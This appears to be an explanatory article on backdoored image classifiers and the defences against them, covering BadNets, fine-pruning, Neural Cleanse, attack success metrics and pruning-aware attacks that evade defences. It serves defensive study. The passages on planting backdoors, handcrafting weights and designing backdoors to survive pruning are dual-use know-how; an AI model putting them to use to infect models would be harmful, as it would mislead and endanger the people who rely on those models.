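# Removing backdoors by pruning neurons or refusing infected models, and the data each defence needs

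## What a backdoored model is and what its recipient can do about it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. An attacker can plant a backdoor during training, or afterwards by editing the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A model with a backdoor is called infected, and one without is called clean. Some researchers call backdoors "Trojans".

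In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of the training pictures with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, pasted onto the sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. The resulting network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

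The infected network's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 82.9%, against 88.3% for the clean one. This drop is a clue that the averages don't show, but someone who receives only the infected network has no clean one to compare it with.

### The recipient and the attacker

The recipient is someone who has downloaded a finished model or has paid another party to train one. In the second case, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the user sends the trainer a network design and a training set, and the trainer sends back weights. The user then tests the model on held-out data that the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy reaches some agreed level. A malicious trainer therefore wants the model to reach that level but misbehave whenever the trigger is present. The trainer may add mislabelled examples, change the training settings or set weights by hand, but cannot change the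 network's design, because the user specified it.

The acceptance test misses backdoors because the held-out data contain no triggers. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues planted 90 backdoors, one for each way of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. *PBP* (2024), which deals with malware classifiers, also concludes that good accuracy on held-out data does not establish that a model is trustworthy.

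Retraining a backdoored model for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new classifier got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right, slightly more than the 72.7% for a classifier built the same way from a clean American model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the classifier built from the clean model got 70.2%.

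A defender's options depend on where the attacker intervened. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, compare three situations. Someone who trains a model on a borrowed dataset controls the training and can clean the data first. Someone who uses an outside training platform doesn't control the training but can alter the returned model. Someone who uses a third party's model can modify it if they download the files, but not if it stays on the provider's servers. Defences that search the training set for poisoned examples are of little use in the last two situations. Even a client who supplied the training data cannot rely on them, because, as *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) points out, the server may have trained on different data.

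The attacker may also know which defence the recipient will use and can design the backdoor to evade it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested only about 58% of the defences against such an attacker.

### Kinds of attack

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which is also where most of the attack names come from. A patch attack, like the yellow square, overwrites a small area of the picture with a fixed pattern. A blended attack mixes the pattern into the picture, so each affected pixel becomes λ times the trigger's pixel plus (1 − λ) times the original. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) shows a face with black-framed glasses blended in at λ = 0.2. In the original experiments with the blended attack, poisoning roughly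 one training example in 10,000 gave a success rate above 90%.

Other attacks are harder to see. A warped attack, usually represented in tests by WaNet, bends the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern, and the bend is the trigger. An input-specific attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each picture. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this badly weakens defences that try to reconstruct one fixed trigger. A clean-label attack leaves the correct labels on the poisoned training examples, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong.

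The simplest backdoors send every triggered input to one target class, whereas an all-to-all attack shifts each class to another, whatever the trigger looks like. In the version by Gu and colleagues, a triggered 3 is classified as a 4, a 4 as a 5, and so on, and the attack worked on more than 99% of triggered digits. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, note that some detectors miss such attacks because they assume a single target class.

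An attacker can insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without poisoned data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed the weights of trained networks by hand and kept the attack's success rate above 96% across four datasets and four network designs. They also showed that an attacker who edits weights this way can evade many existing detection and removal methods. This matters to anyone who downloads a model, because whoever hosts the file can edit it.

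### Neurons, activations and channels

Pruning works on neurons, the units that make up each layer of a network. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. For a whole layer this is

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_{i−1} holds the outputs of the previous layer, w_i the weights, b_i the biases and φ the function. The outputs a_i are the layer's activations. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With ReLU a neuron can be completely silent on one kind of input and active on another. A neuron whose average activation on clean inputs is zero, or close to it, is a dormant neuron.

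Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the picture. The grid of results from one filter is an output channel. Pruning a neuron in such a layer means removing a whole channel, as *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) makes explicit. The paper uses AlexNet, an early image network, for speech recognition. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, so pruning that layer means choosing which of them to set to zero.

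There is some reason to expect that pruning can remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues compared average activations on clean and triggered road signs and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by ten and repeated the Swedish experiment, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 49.7% on triggered signs, but only from 74.9% to 71.3% on ordinary signs. So these neurons carried at least part of the backdoor. But the researchers found them by feeding in the trigger. A recipient does not have the trigger and has to find the neurons another way, for instance by looking for those that stay inactive on clean inputs.

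### Measuring the backdoor and the defence

Two numbers describe an infected model. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose a model classifies 930 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. Of the 1,000 pictures, 100 belong to the attacker's target class. A tester adds the trigger to the other 900, and the model assigns 855 of them to the target class, so the attack success rate is 95%. Guo and colleagues leave out pictures of the target class because the model should assign them to that class even without the trigger.

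If pruning brings those counts down to 915 and 27, clean accuracy is 91.5% and the attack success rate is 3%, which most people would call a successful repair. For attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, Liu and colleagues instead calculate the success rate by dividing accuracy on triggered inputs by accuracy on clean inputs and subtracting the result from one. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the second counts any mistake on a triggered input as a success for the attacker.

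Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate. Researchers know it because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a recipient can measure only clean accuracy. A low success rate in a paper is therefore evidence about the defence method, and recipients can't measure the rate for a model they have downloaded.

Detectors need a different measure, called AUC. A detector gives each model a suspicion score, and its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three infected models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2, the infected model scores higher in five of the six possible infected-clean pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

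AUC measures how well a detector ranks models and doesn't depend on the threshold, which the recipient has to choose. At a threshold of 0.6, this detector catches two of the three infected models and passes both clean ones. At 0.3, it catches all three infected models but also rejects one of the clean ones.

### Pruning, refusing or retraining

The recipient's options depend first on their access to the model. A recipient who has the weights (white-box access) can read activations, remove neurons and train the model further. A recipient with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, usually a probability for each class. They can't prune the model, but they may still be able to detect a backdoor and refuse the model, because some detectors need only the outputs.

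Guo and colleagues write that once a detector has flagged a model, the defender can stop using the model or try to remove the backdoor. They add that a defender can skip detection and apply the removal method to every model as a precaution, provided the method does little harm to clean models. A good removal method keeps accuracy near its original level and brings the attack success rate close to zero.

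A recipient can refuse an infected model or try to repair it. DFBScanner, the detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), only detects whether a model is infected, and the paper leaves repair to future work. If such a detector flags a model, the recipient has to find another, and a false alarm means discarding a good one. Repair lets the recipient keep the model, but they cannot directly check that the backdoor is gone. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, started with detection and put more weight on removal in its later years. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recommends redundant defences and concludes that detection and removal are both still difficult enough to need further research.

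A recipient with a full, trustworthy training set and enough computing power can avoid the suspect weights by retraining from scratch. Recipients usually turn to someone else for a model because they lack one or the other. Fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on clean data, is much faster. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet within an hour, whereas training it from scratch could take more than six days. But fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights and may leave the backdoor in place.

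The choice therefore turns on three resources: clean inputs, models already labelled as clean or infected, and computation.

| Option | Access | Clean inputs | Labelled models | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | Weights | A held-out set, to choose neurons and check accuracy | None | Running the model on the held-out set, plus any fine-tuning |
| Refuse, using a classifier trained on other models | Outputs can be enough | A set for training the example models | Clean models, and usually infected ones too | Training the example models and the classifier |
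| Retrain from scratch | Network design | A full training set | None | A complete training run |

The classifier in the middle row is a meta-classifier, which takes a model or that model's outputs as input and labels the model "clean" or "infected". The example models used to train it are called shadow models. Xu and colleagues train their own shadow models, so they need clean data and computing time instead of a supply of already labelled models.

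### The complaint about data

A common objection to both defences is that they need data the recipient does not have. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) argues that choosing which neurons to prune by their activations ignores how neurons work together, so these methods miss the neurons that matter, remove many others, and need "a relatively large amount of clean data". *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) warns that pruning or fine-tuning can greatly reduce accuracy when clean data are scarce. *DeepPayload* (2021) raises a similar objection for models already in use, because existing defences need either training or tests on a large set of samples. Two of these papers propose their own defences and the third proposes an attack, so none is a neutral survey.

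The objection to refusing infected models is that a meta-classifier needs many labelled models, both infected and clean. Abad and colleagues object to defences that depend on auxiliary models because someone has to train them, often from scratch, which may be infeasible for large models or datasets.

"Clean data" can mean the clean data used to train a model, or a separate set of trusted inputs that played no part in training. Abad and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect users of a public model to have the first kind, but describe access to the second as a standard assumption in the field. For example, someone who downloads a road-sign classifier will rarely have its original training pictures, but can photograph some signs.

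## Pruning neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues needed the trigger to find the neurons that responded to it. Liu and colleagues proposed looking for such neurons with clean inputs alone. They reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor and still perform its main task. They argued that the backdoor probably uses neurons that the main task doesn't, so those neurons should be dormant on clean inputs.

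This idea, the dormant-neuron hypothesis, fitted what Liu and colleagues saw in two more infected networks, one for recognising faces and one for spoken digits. Engineers already pruned networks to reduce the computation they needed, and had found they could remove a large share of the neurons with little loss of accuracy.

### The procedure

The defender needs the model's weights and a held-out set of clean, labelled inputs. The steps are as follows.

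1. Choose a layer. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, because later layers encode features sparsely and removing neurons there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.
2. Run the clean inputs x₁, …, x_N through the network and calculate each neuron's average activation, ā_k = (1/N) Σ a_k(x_n). For a convolutional channel, a_k(x_n) can be the average over its grid of values.
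3. Sort the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
4. Set the lowest neuron to zero and measure clean accuracy again.
5. Carry on up the list until clean accuracy has fallen by more than an amount chosen in advance.

The defender has to rank the neurons only once, because removing one does not change the activations of the others in the same layer. The method needs no training, so the only computation is running the model. A defender who stores the layer's outputs can rerun only the layers after it.

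Since the recipient cannot measure the attack success rate, they prune until clean accuracy falls to the lowest level they will accept, hoping this removes the backdoor. If the held-out set is small, sampling error can make the measured accuracy unreliable.

### An example with eight channels

Suppose the last convolutional layer has eight channels. Two never fire, two fire only when the trigger is present, and four are used for the ordinary task. The defender will accept a loss of up to 4 percentage points of clean accuracy. The numbers below are invented.

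| Channel removed | Average on clean inputs | Average on triggered inputs | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 2.9 | 95% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 3.4 | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 93% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 88% | 2% |

Removing channels 1 and 2 changes nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs use them. Removing channels 3 and 4 destroys the backdoor without affecting clean accuracy. Pruning from channel 5 onwards reduces accuracy on the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases in their networks.

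Removing channel 6 takes clean accuracy below the 91% minimum, so the defender puts it back and keeps the version with five channels removed. Pruning never reaches channels 7 and 8, whose clean averages are 1.1 and 1.6. The defender sees only the clean averages and the clean accuracy, and cannot tell from them that the backdoor disappeared with channel 4. The defender therefore also removes channel 5, which lowers clean accuracy by 2 points without any further effect on the backdoor.

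A stricter rule would have saved those 2 points here, but it is riskier. If channel 3 had an average response of 0.5 on clean inputs, it would come after channel 5 in the ranking, and a defender who stopped at the first loss of accuracy would never reach it. If its average were 1.2, it would come after channel 6, and even a defender who allowed a 4-point loss would not prune it. The method works only if the backdoor's neurons respond less to clean inputs than most of the neurons the task needs.

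### The three original experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 2018 on three attacks from earlier papers.

The first attack was on DeepID, a face recognition network with three convolutional layers. The dataset had 100 images of each of 1,283 people, and the researchers used 90% of the images for training. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. They picked 180 people at random, superimposed the sunglasses on their faces and labelled the results as one target person. The trained network classified 97.8% of clean images correctly and identified everyone wearing the sunglasses as the target.

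The speech experiment used AlexNet, with 3,000 training recordings of the ten spoken digits and 1,684 test recordings. The trigger was a fixed noise pattern, and the attack was all-to-all, meaning each triggered digit was meant to be classified as the next digit up. The training set also included 300 poisoned recordings. Accuracy on clean recordings was 99%, but the attack succeeded only 77% of the time.

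The traffic-sign experiment used 6,889 training images, 1,724 test images and Faster R-CNN, a network that first locates the signs in a picture and then classifies them. The trigger was a Post-it note. The researchers added a triggered copy of every training image with a randomly chosen wrong label, so the attacker's aim was to cause any misclassification. Clean accuracy was 85%, and the attack success rate, calculated from the ratio of triggered to clean accuracy, was 99.2%.

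With an allowance of 4 points of clean accuracy, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (The paper's starting rates differ by about a point from one measurement to another.)

In all three networks, the attack success rate stayed high until the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, then fell sharply. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. If a defender had removed only the least active fifth of the neurons, the attack would probably still have worked.

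### Adding fine-tuning

A recipient who can train a network might prefer to skip pruning and fine-tune the model on clean data. Liu and colleagues explain why this can fail. Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error on clean data changes with that weight. For a ReLU neuron with output a = max(0, w·x + b), the gradient is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise,

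where L is the error and x is the neuron's input. If w·x + b is negative on every clean input, the gradient is always zero and w never changes. The weights that carry the neuron's output to the next layer stay the same too, because their gradients are multiples of a, which is also zero. The neuron therefore comes through fine-tuning intact and can still fire when the trigger appears.

The argument applies only to the weights attached to the silent neuron. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which can alter the signal that a triggered input sends to the neuron, so the backdoor may weaken anyway.

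Fine-pruning combines the two operations. The defender prunes first, to remove the silent neurons, and then fine-tunes what is left, which also recovers some of the accuracy that pruning cost. Liu and colleagues reported these results for the three original attacks, with clean accuracy first and attack success second:

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
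| Speech | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |

The speech and traffic-sign results fit the explanation. Fine-tuning alone left much of the speech backdoor and nearly all of the traffic-sign backdoor intact, while pruning before fine-tuning weakened both much more. Fine-pruning did somewhat better than pruning alone, which left attack success rates of 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

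The remaining 28.8% for traffic signs overstates the backdoor's effect, because it includes mistakes the network would have made without a backdoor. The paper's formula implies that the repaired network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, compared with less than 1% before the repair.

The face result fits this explanation less well, because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely. It could not have done so by changing the weights of neurons that were truly silent on clean data. Perhaps the backdoor neurons fired a little on clean faces, or perhaps changes to earlier layers stopped the trigger from activating them. Either way, a recipient cannot assume that a repair succeeds because of pruning.

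### An attacker who expects pruning

The dormant-neuron hypothesis describes what ordinary poisoning tends to produce, but an attacker can avoid that pattern. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training and expects the defender to prune can make clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, leaving the rest silent on both. In their face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant whatever the input. A defender who prunes neurons in order of activity, starting with the least active, removes neurons that do nothing before reaching those that the backdoor and the ordinary task share.

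This is possible because a backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own. A ReLU neuron's output can be any non-negative number, so the backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron fires. It can also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs would activate.

Pruning alone failed against this attack. In the face network, the attack success rate did not fall until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, pruning could still reduce the success rate to 13%, but the loss in clean accuracy rose from 4 points to 55. In the traffic-sign network, the success rate stayed high even as pruning reduced accuracy.

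The researchers responded with fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning. Neurons that serve both the clean task and the backdoor are active on clean inputs, so they have non-zero gradients and fine-tuning can change them. Fine-pruning reduced the new attack's success rate from 99.8% to 0% for faces, from 78% to 0% for speech and from 89.9% to 36.6% for traffic signs. With fine-tuning alone, the success rates were 0%, 52% and 41.9%, respectively.

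Liu and colleagues then treated the choice of defence as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and the attacker wants that score to be as low as possible. For speech recognition the scores were:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning scores higher in both columns, so the defender should choose it whatever the attacker does. For traffic signs, the same calculation gives 0.585 and 0.508 for fine-pruning, and −0.064 and 0.453 for fine-tuning. For faces, the two defences score almost the same.

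Liu and colleagues also write that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. Their traffic-sign results support this, but in their speech results, a defender who fine-tunes scores lower against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one.

The game includes only two attacks, and neither was designed to survive fine-pruning. An attacker who prepares for fine-pruning has an advantage, because fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker supplied. Fine-tuning tends to settle on nearby weights that give low error on clean data, and the backdoor may still work with those weights. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to retraining from scratch, but they leave open how much is enough. They also caution that all their networks were convolutional and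 used ReLU, so the results may not carry over to other designs.

### Tests against newer attacks

The 2018 figures cover three early attacks. Researchers have since tested fine-pruning on many more attacks, because it has become a standard baseline. Abad and colleagues found that it was the third most common baseline in the papers they reviewed.

The broadest recent test comes from Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*. They combined eight attacks, four network designs, three image datasets and three poisoning rates, which makes 288 infected models. They repaired each model with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, that means 20, 100 and 1,000 images in total. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it means 400, 2,000 and 20,000. The median results for fine-pruning were:

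| Clean images per class | Attack success | Relative loss of clean accuracy | Shortfall on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5% | 3.2% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 6.2% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 12.4% | 0.4% | 36.7% |

The last column measures how far the repaired model falls short of labelling triggered images correctly. It is 1 − η/α, where η is the share of triggered images that the repaired model gets right and α is the clean accuracy before the repair. If α was 90%, a shortfall of 36.7% means the model now gets about 57% of triggered images right. In a typical case, fine-pruning stopped most triggered images from going to the attacker's class, but many of them ended up in another wrong class, which is still a serious fault in a road-sign classifier.

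More clean data didn't steadily lower the attack success rate. With 100 images per class, the typical repaired model lost almost no accuracy, but its attack success rate was higher than that of the typical model repaired with 10 images per class.

Fine-pruning nevertheless left a lower median attack success rate than five later pruning methods at all three data levels. Only the researchers' own pruning method did better. They had no reason to favour fine-pruning, so the comparison with the other five is fairly credible. It also agrees with their earlier comparison of sixteen defences, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024). By their later account, they found in that study that newer pruning methods rarely improved on fine-pruning consistently.

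Modern fine-tuning methods removed more of the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy when clean data were scarce. One of them, SAU, kept the median attack success rate at about 2% throughout, but lost 23.5% of clean accuracy with two images per class.

Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, came to a much less favourable view. They infected a standard image network, ResNet18, with twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, and gave fine-pruning clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. Seven of the twelve attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The other five fell below 20%. Some of the attack success rates were:

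| Attack | Type | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 44.0% | 71.7% |
| Blend | Blended pattern | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| WaNet | Warped image | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| IAD | Different trigger for each input | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | Clean-label | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| DFST | Attacker controls the training | 2.1% | 93.8% |
| DFBA | Edited weights, one neuron per layer | 10.1% | 0.03% |

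Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.2 points in this test, so it failed because it left backdoors in place, not because it damaged the models. The DFBA result is expected under the dormant-neuron hypothesis, since DFBA routes the backdoor through a single neuron in each layer.

The comparison with plain fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with the 2018 paper. Fine-tuning alone left a lower attack success rate for nine of the twelve attacks, although Xu and Koffas gave it only a fifth as much clean data. The gap was very large for DFST. Training details, such as the step size used in fine-tuning, may matter more than whether the defender prunes first.

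Much of the difference between the two 2025 tests seems to come from the choice of attacks. The twelve attacks in the second test have a median success rate of about 83% after fine-pruning, far above the medians that Dunnett and colleagues report. But only five of those attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, IAD and Bpp) appear in both tests, and their median is 18.9%, not far from 12.4%. A median can also be low even when fine-pruning fails completely against some attacks, such as the blended attack in the table.

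Tests disagree about how fine-pruning ranks. Xu and Koffas call it the weakest of four pruning defences, and say they expected this because it follows ordinary pruning practice and was not designed around how backdoors work. Their ranking comes from one network design and one dataset. Dunnett and colleagues found that some newer pruning methods, including one that did very well for Xu and Koffas, performed unevenly across network designs or attacks. In a large comparison of other defences, Abad and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the dataset, the network and the trigger.

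The amount pruned also matters. In an earlier study, published in 2023, Abad and colleagues applied fine-pruning to four networks that had learned CIFAR-10 by transfer learning, which retrains only the later layers of an existing network. Removing 90% of the neurons almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor, with no noticeable loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning alone sharply cut the success rates of WaNet and SSBA, which gives each image a different, invisible trigger. These two backdoors were weaker to begin with, with success rates of at most 59% and 90% respectively. The study describes fine-pruning as removing the most active neurons, which is the reverse of the 2018 procedure.

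Papers that propose new attacks often report that fine-pruning fails, though that result makes their attacks look stronger. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) found that fine-pruning could remove its backdoor only with a substantial loss of clean accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a model that generates molecules instead of classifying pictures. After pruning 10% of the neurons and then fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 95%. It was 67% with 20% pruned and 54% with 30% pruned, but at 30% the share of valid molecules in clean use had fallen to 86%.

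These failures don't mean that the backdoor has no identifiable neurons. Xu and Koffas measured how much each channel's output changes when they add the trigger to a clean input:

TAC_k = (1/|D|) Σ ‖f_k(x) − f_k(G(x))‖,

where D is a set of clean inputs, f_k(x) is the output of channel k and G(x) is the same input with the trigger. The scores were much higher in infected models than in clean ones, with some neurons standing out from the rest. Other ways of choosing neurons can also succeed where fine-pruning fails. Against the blended attack, a later method called adversarial neuron pruning reduced the success rate to 0.3%, while fine-pruning left it at 99.99%.

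The weakness therefore seems to be that the defence chooses which neurons to remove by how inactive they are on clean inputs. Ranking neurons by their response to the trigger would be more direct, and methods such as Neural Cleanse first try to reconstruct the trigger so that they can do this.

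## Pruning neurons that respond to a reconstructed trigger

A recipient has to estimate the trigger before ranking neurons by their response to it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this with the model's weights and a set of clean inputs. The method both detects and removes backdoors, so a recipient can also use it to decide whether a model needs repair.

Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut to a class. Making a clean road-sign classifier label every picture a stop sign requires a large change, because the change has to outweigh whatever else is in the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor to "stop sign", a change the size of a Post-it note is enough for every picture. For each class, the defender therefore finds the smallest change that sends all inputs to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

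### Reconstructing the trigger

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Adding the trigger to a picture x produces a new picture A(x, m, Δ). Its value at row i, column j and colour channel c is

x′_{i,j,c} = (1 − m_{i,j}) x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j} Δ_{i,j,c}.

The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The mask for a solid 4 × 4 patch is 1 at the patch's sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else.

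For each class y_t, the defender searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ|m|

over the clean pictures x in a set X. Here f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network confidently assigns the altered picture to y_t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent changes the mask and the pattern. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still went to the chosen class.

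A model with ten classes gives ten masks, one for each. If the model is infected, the mask for the target class should be no larger than the attacker's trigger, because that trigger is also a solution.

### Finding the class that stands out

Suppose the ten masks have sizes 90, 95, 100, 102, 105, 98, 110, 93, 101 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 9, 4, 1, 3, 6, 1, 11, 6, 2 and 79, and the median of those distances is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 7.4, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this estimate, so the last class has an index of 79/7.4, or about 10.7.

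Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The next smallest mask, 90, has an index of 1.2. Medians suit this test because an extreme value barely changes them. If the test used the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the small mask would increase that standard deviation, and its index would be only about 2.9.

The researchers ran the test on six infected models and their clean counterparts. They infected four themselves, using the BadNets method with a white square that covered about 1% of the picture. These models classified handwritten digits (10 classes), German traffic signs (43), faces from the PubFig collection (65) and faces from YouTube (1,283). The other two were face networks, each with 2,622 classes, from an earlier study of the Trojan Attack. In that attack, the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons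 and then retrains the network. The triggers in these two models, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the picture.

All six infected models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones had an index below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the target class. In the YouTube model, it flagged 23 uninfected people along with the real target.

These searches used the training pictures, which a recipient rarely has. When Wang and colleagues used half of the test pictures instead, they could still tell infected models from clean ones. For PubFig that meant 325 pictures, or about five per person.

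### Pruning and unlearning

To choose which neurons to remove, the defender runs N clean inputs through the network with and without the reconstructed trigger. The average difference for neuron k is

d_k = (1/N) Σ [a_k(A(x_n, m, Δ)) − a_k(x_n)].

The defender sets neurons to zero in order, starting with the largest difference, and stops when the reconstructed trigger no longer works. Fine-pruning has no such stopping signal. In the traffic-sign model, the success rates of the real and reconstructed triggers fell similarly as the defender pruned more neurons.

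Wang and colleagues first pruned the second-to-last layer, then tried others:

| Model | Layer pruned | Neurons removed | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Second to last | About 30% | Nearly 0% | 5.1 points |
| Digits and PubFig faces | Second to last | 10–30% | 0% | Similar |
| YouTube faces | Second to last | – | 1.6% | 16.2 points |
| All four BadNets models | Last convolutional | At most 8% | Under 1% | Under 0.8 points |
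| Trojan Attack, square trigger | Second to last | 30% | 87.3% | – |

The YouTube model lost so much accuracy because its second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and those used by the backdoor are mixed with those used for ordinary faces. Pruning the last convolutional layer avoided the problem. Starting with the neurons that respond to the trigger removes the backdoor much sooner than fine-pruning, which had to remove more than two-thirds of the same layer in the 2018 experiments.

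Removing only the few most responsive neurons is not enough to disable a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues kept the most responsive 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer and silenced the rest, the attack still worked. But they had to remove nearly 30% of that layer to stop the attack on traffic signs, because less responsive neurons can also carry the backdoor.

Another option is unlearning, in which the defender pastes the reconstructed trigger onto some clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and briefly trains the network on them along with unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues made one pass through a tenth of the training data, or all of it for PubFig, and added the trigger to a fifth of the pictures. As a control, they fine-tuned on clean pictures alone. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

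| Model | Before | Unlearning | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5% / 99.9% | 97.7% / 0.6% | 97.4% / 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 96.5% / 97.4% | 92.9% / 0.1% | 92.0% / 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5% / 97.2% | 97.9% / 6.7% | 97.8% / 95.1% |
| PubFig faces | 95.7% / 97.0% | 97.4% / 6.1% | 97.7% / 93.3% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 70.8% / 99.9% | 79.2% / 3.7% | 79.5% / 10.9% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 71.4% / 97.6% | 78.8% / 0.0% | 79.5% / 0.0% |

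In the control, extra training on clean pictures barely weakened the backdoors in the four BadNets models, so the defence's effect on those models came mainly from the reconstructed trigger. In the two Trojan Attack models, clean pictures accounted for most or all of the effect.

Unlearning repaired the Trojan Attack models better than pruning did, but pruning the last convolutional layer was at least as good for the BadNets models, although Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the better repair. On the BadNets models, pruning left lower attack success rates for both sets of faces and reduced accuracy less for traffic signs. Pruning also needs no training, although the defender may have to try several layers.

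### When the reconstruction differs from the real trigger

The search finds the smallest change that works, which may not be the attacker's trigger. For the BadNets models, the reconstructions were in the right place and looked roughly like the real triggers. For the model with the square Trojan Attack trigger, the real mask had a size of 3,481, while the reconstructed mask had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture. Both triggers worked, but they activated different neurons.

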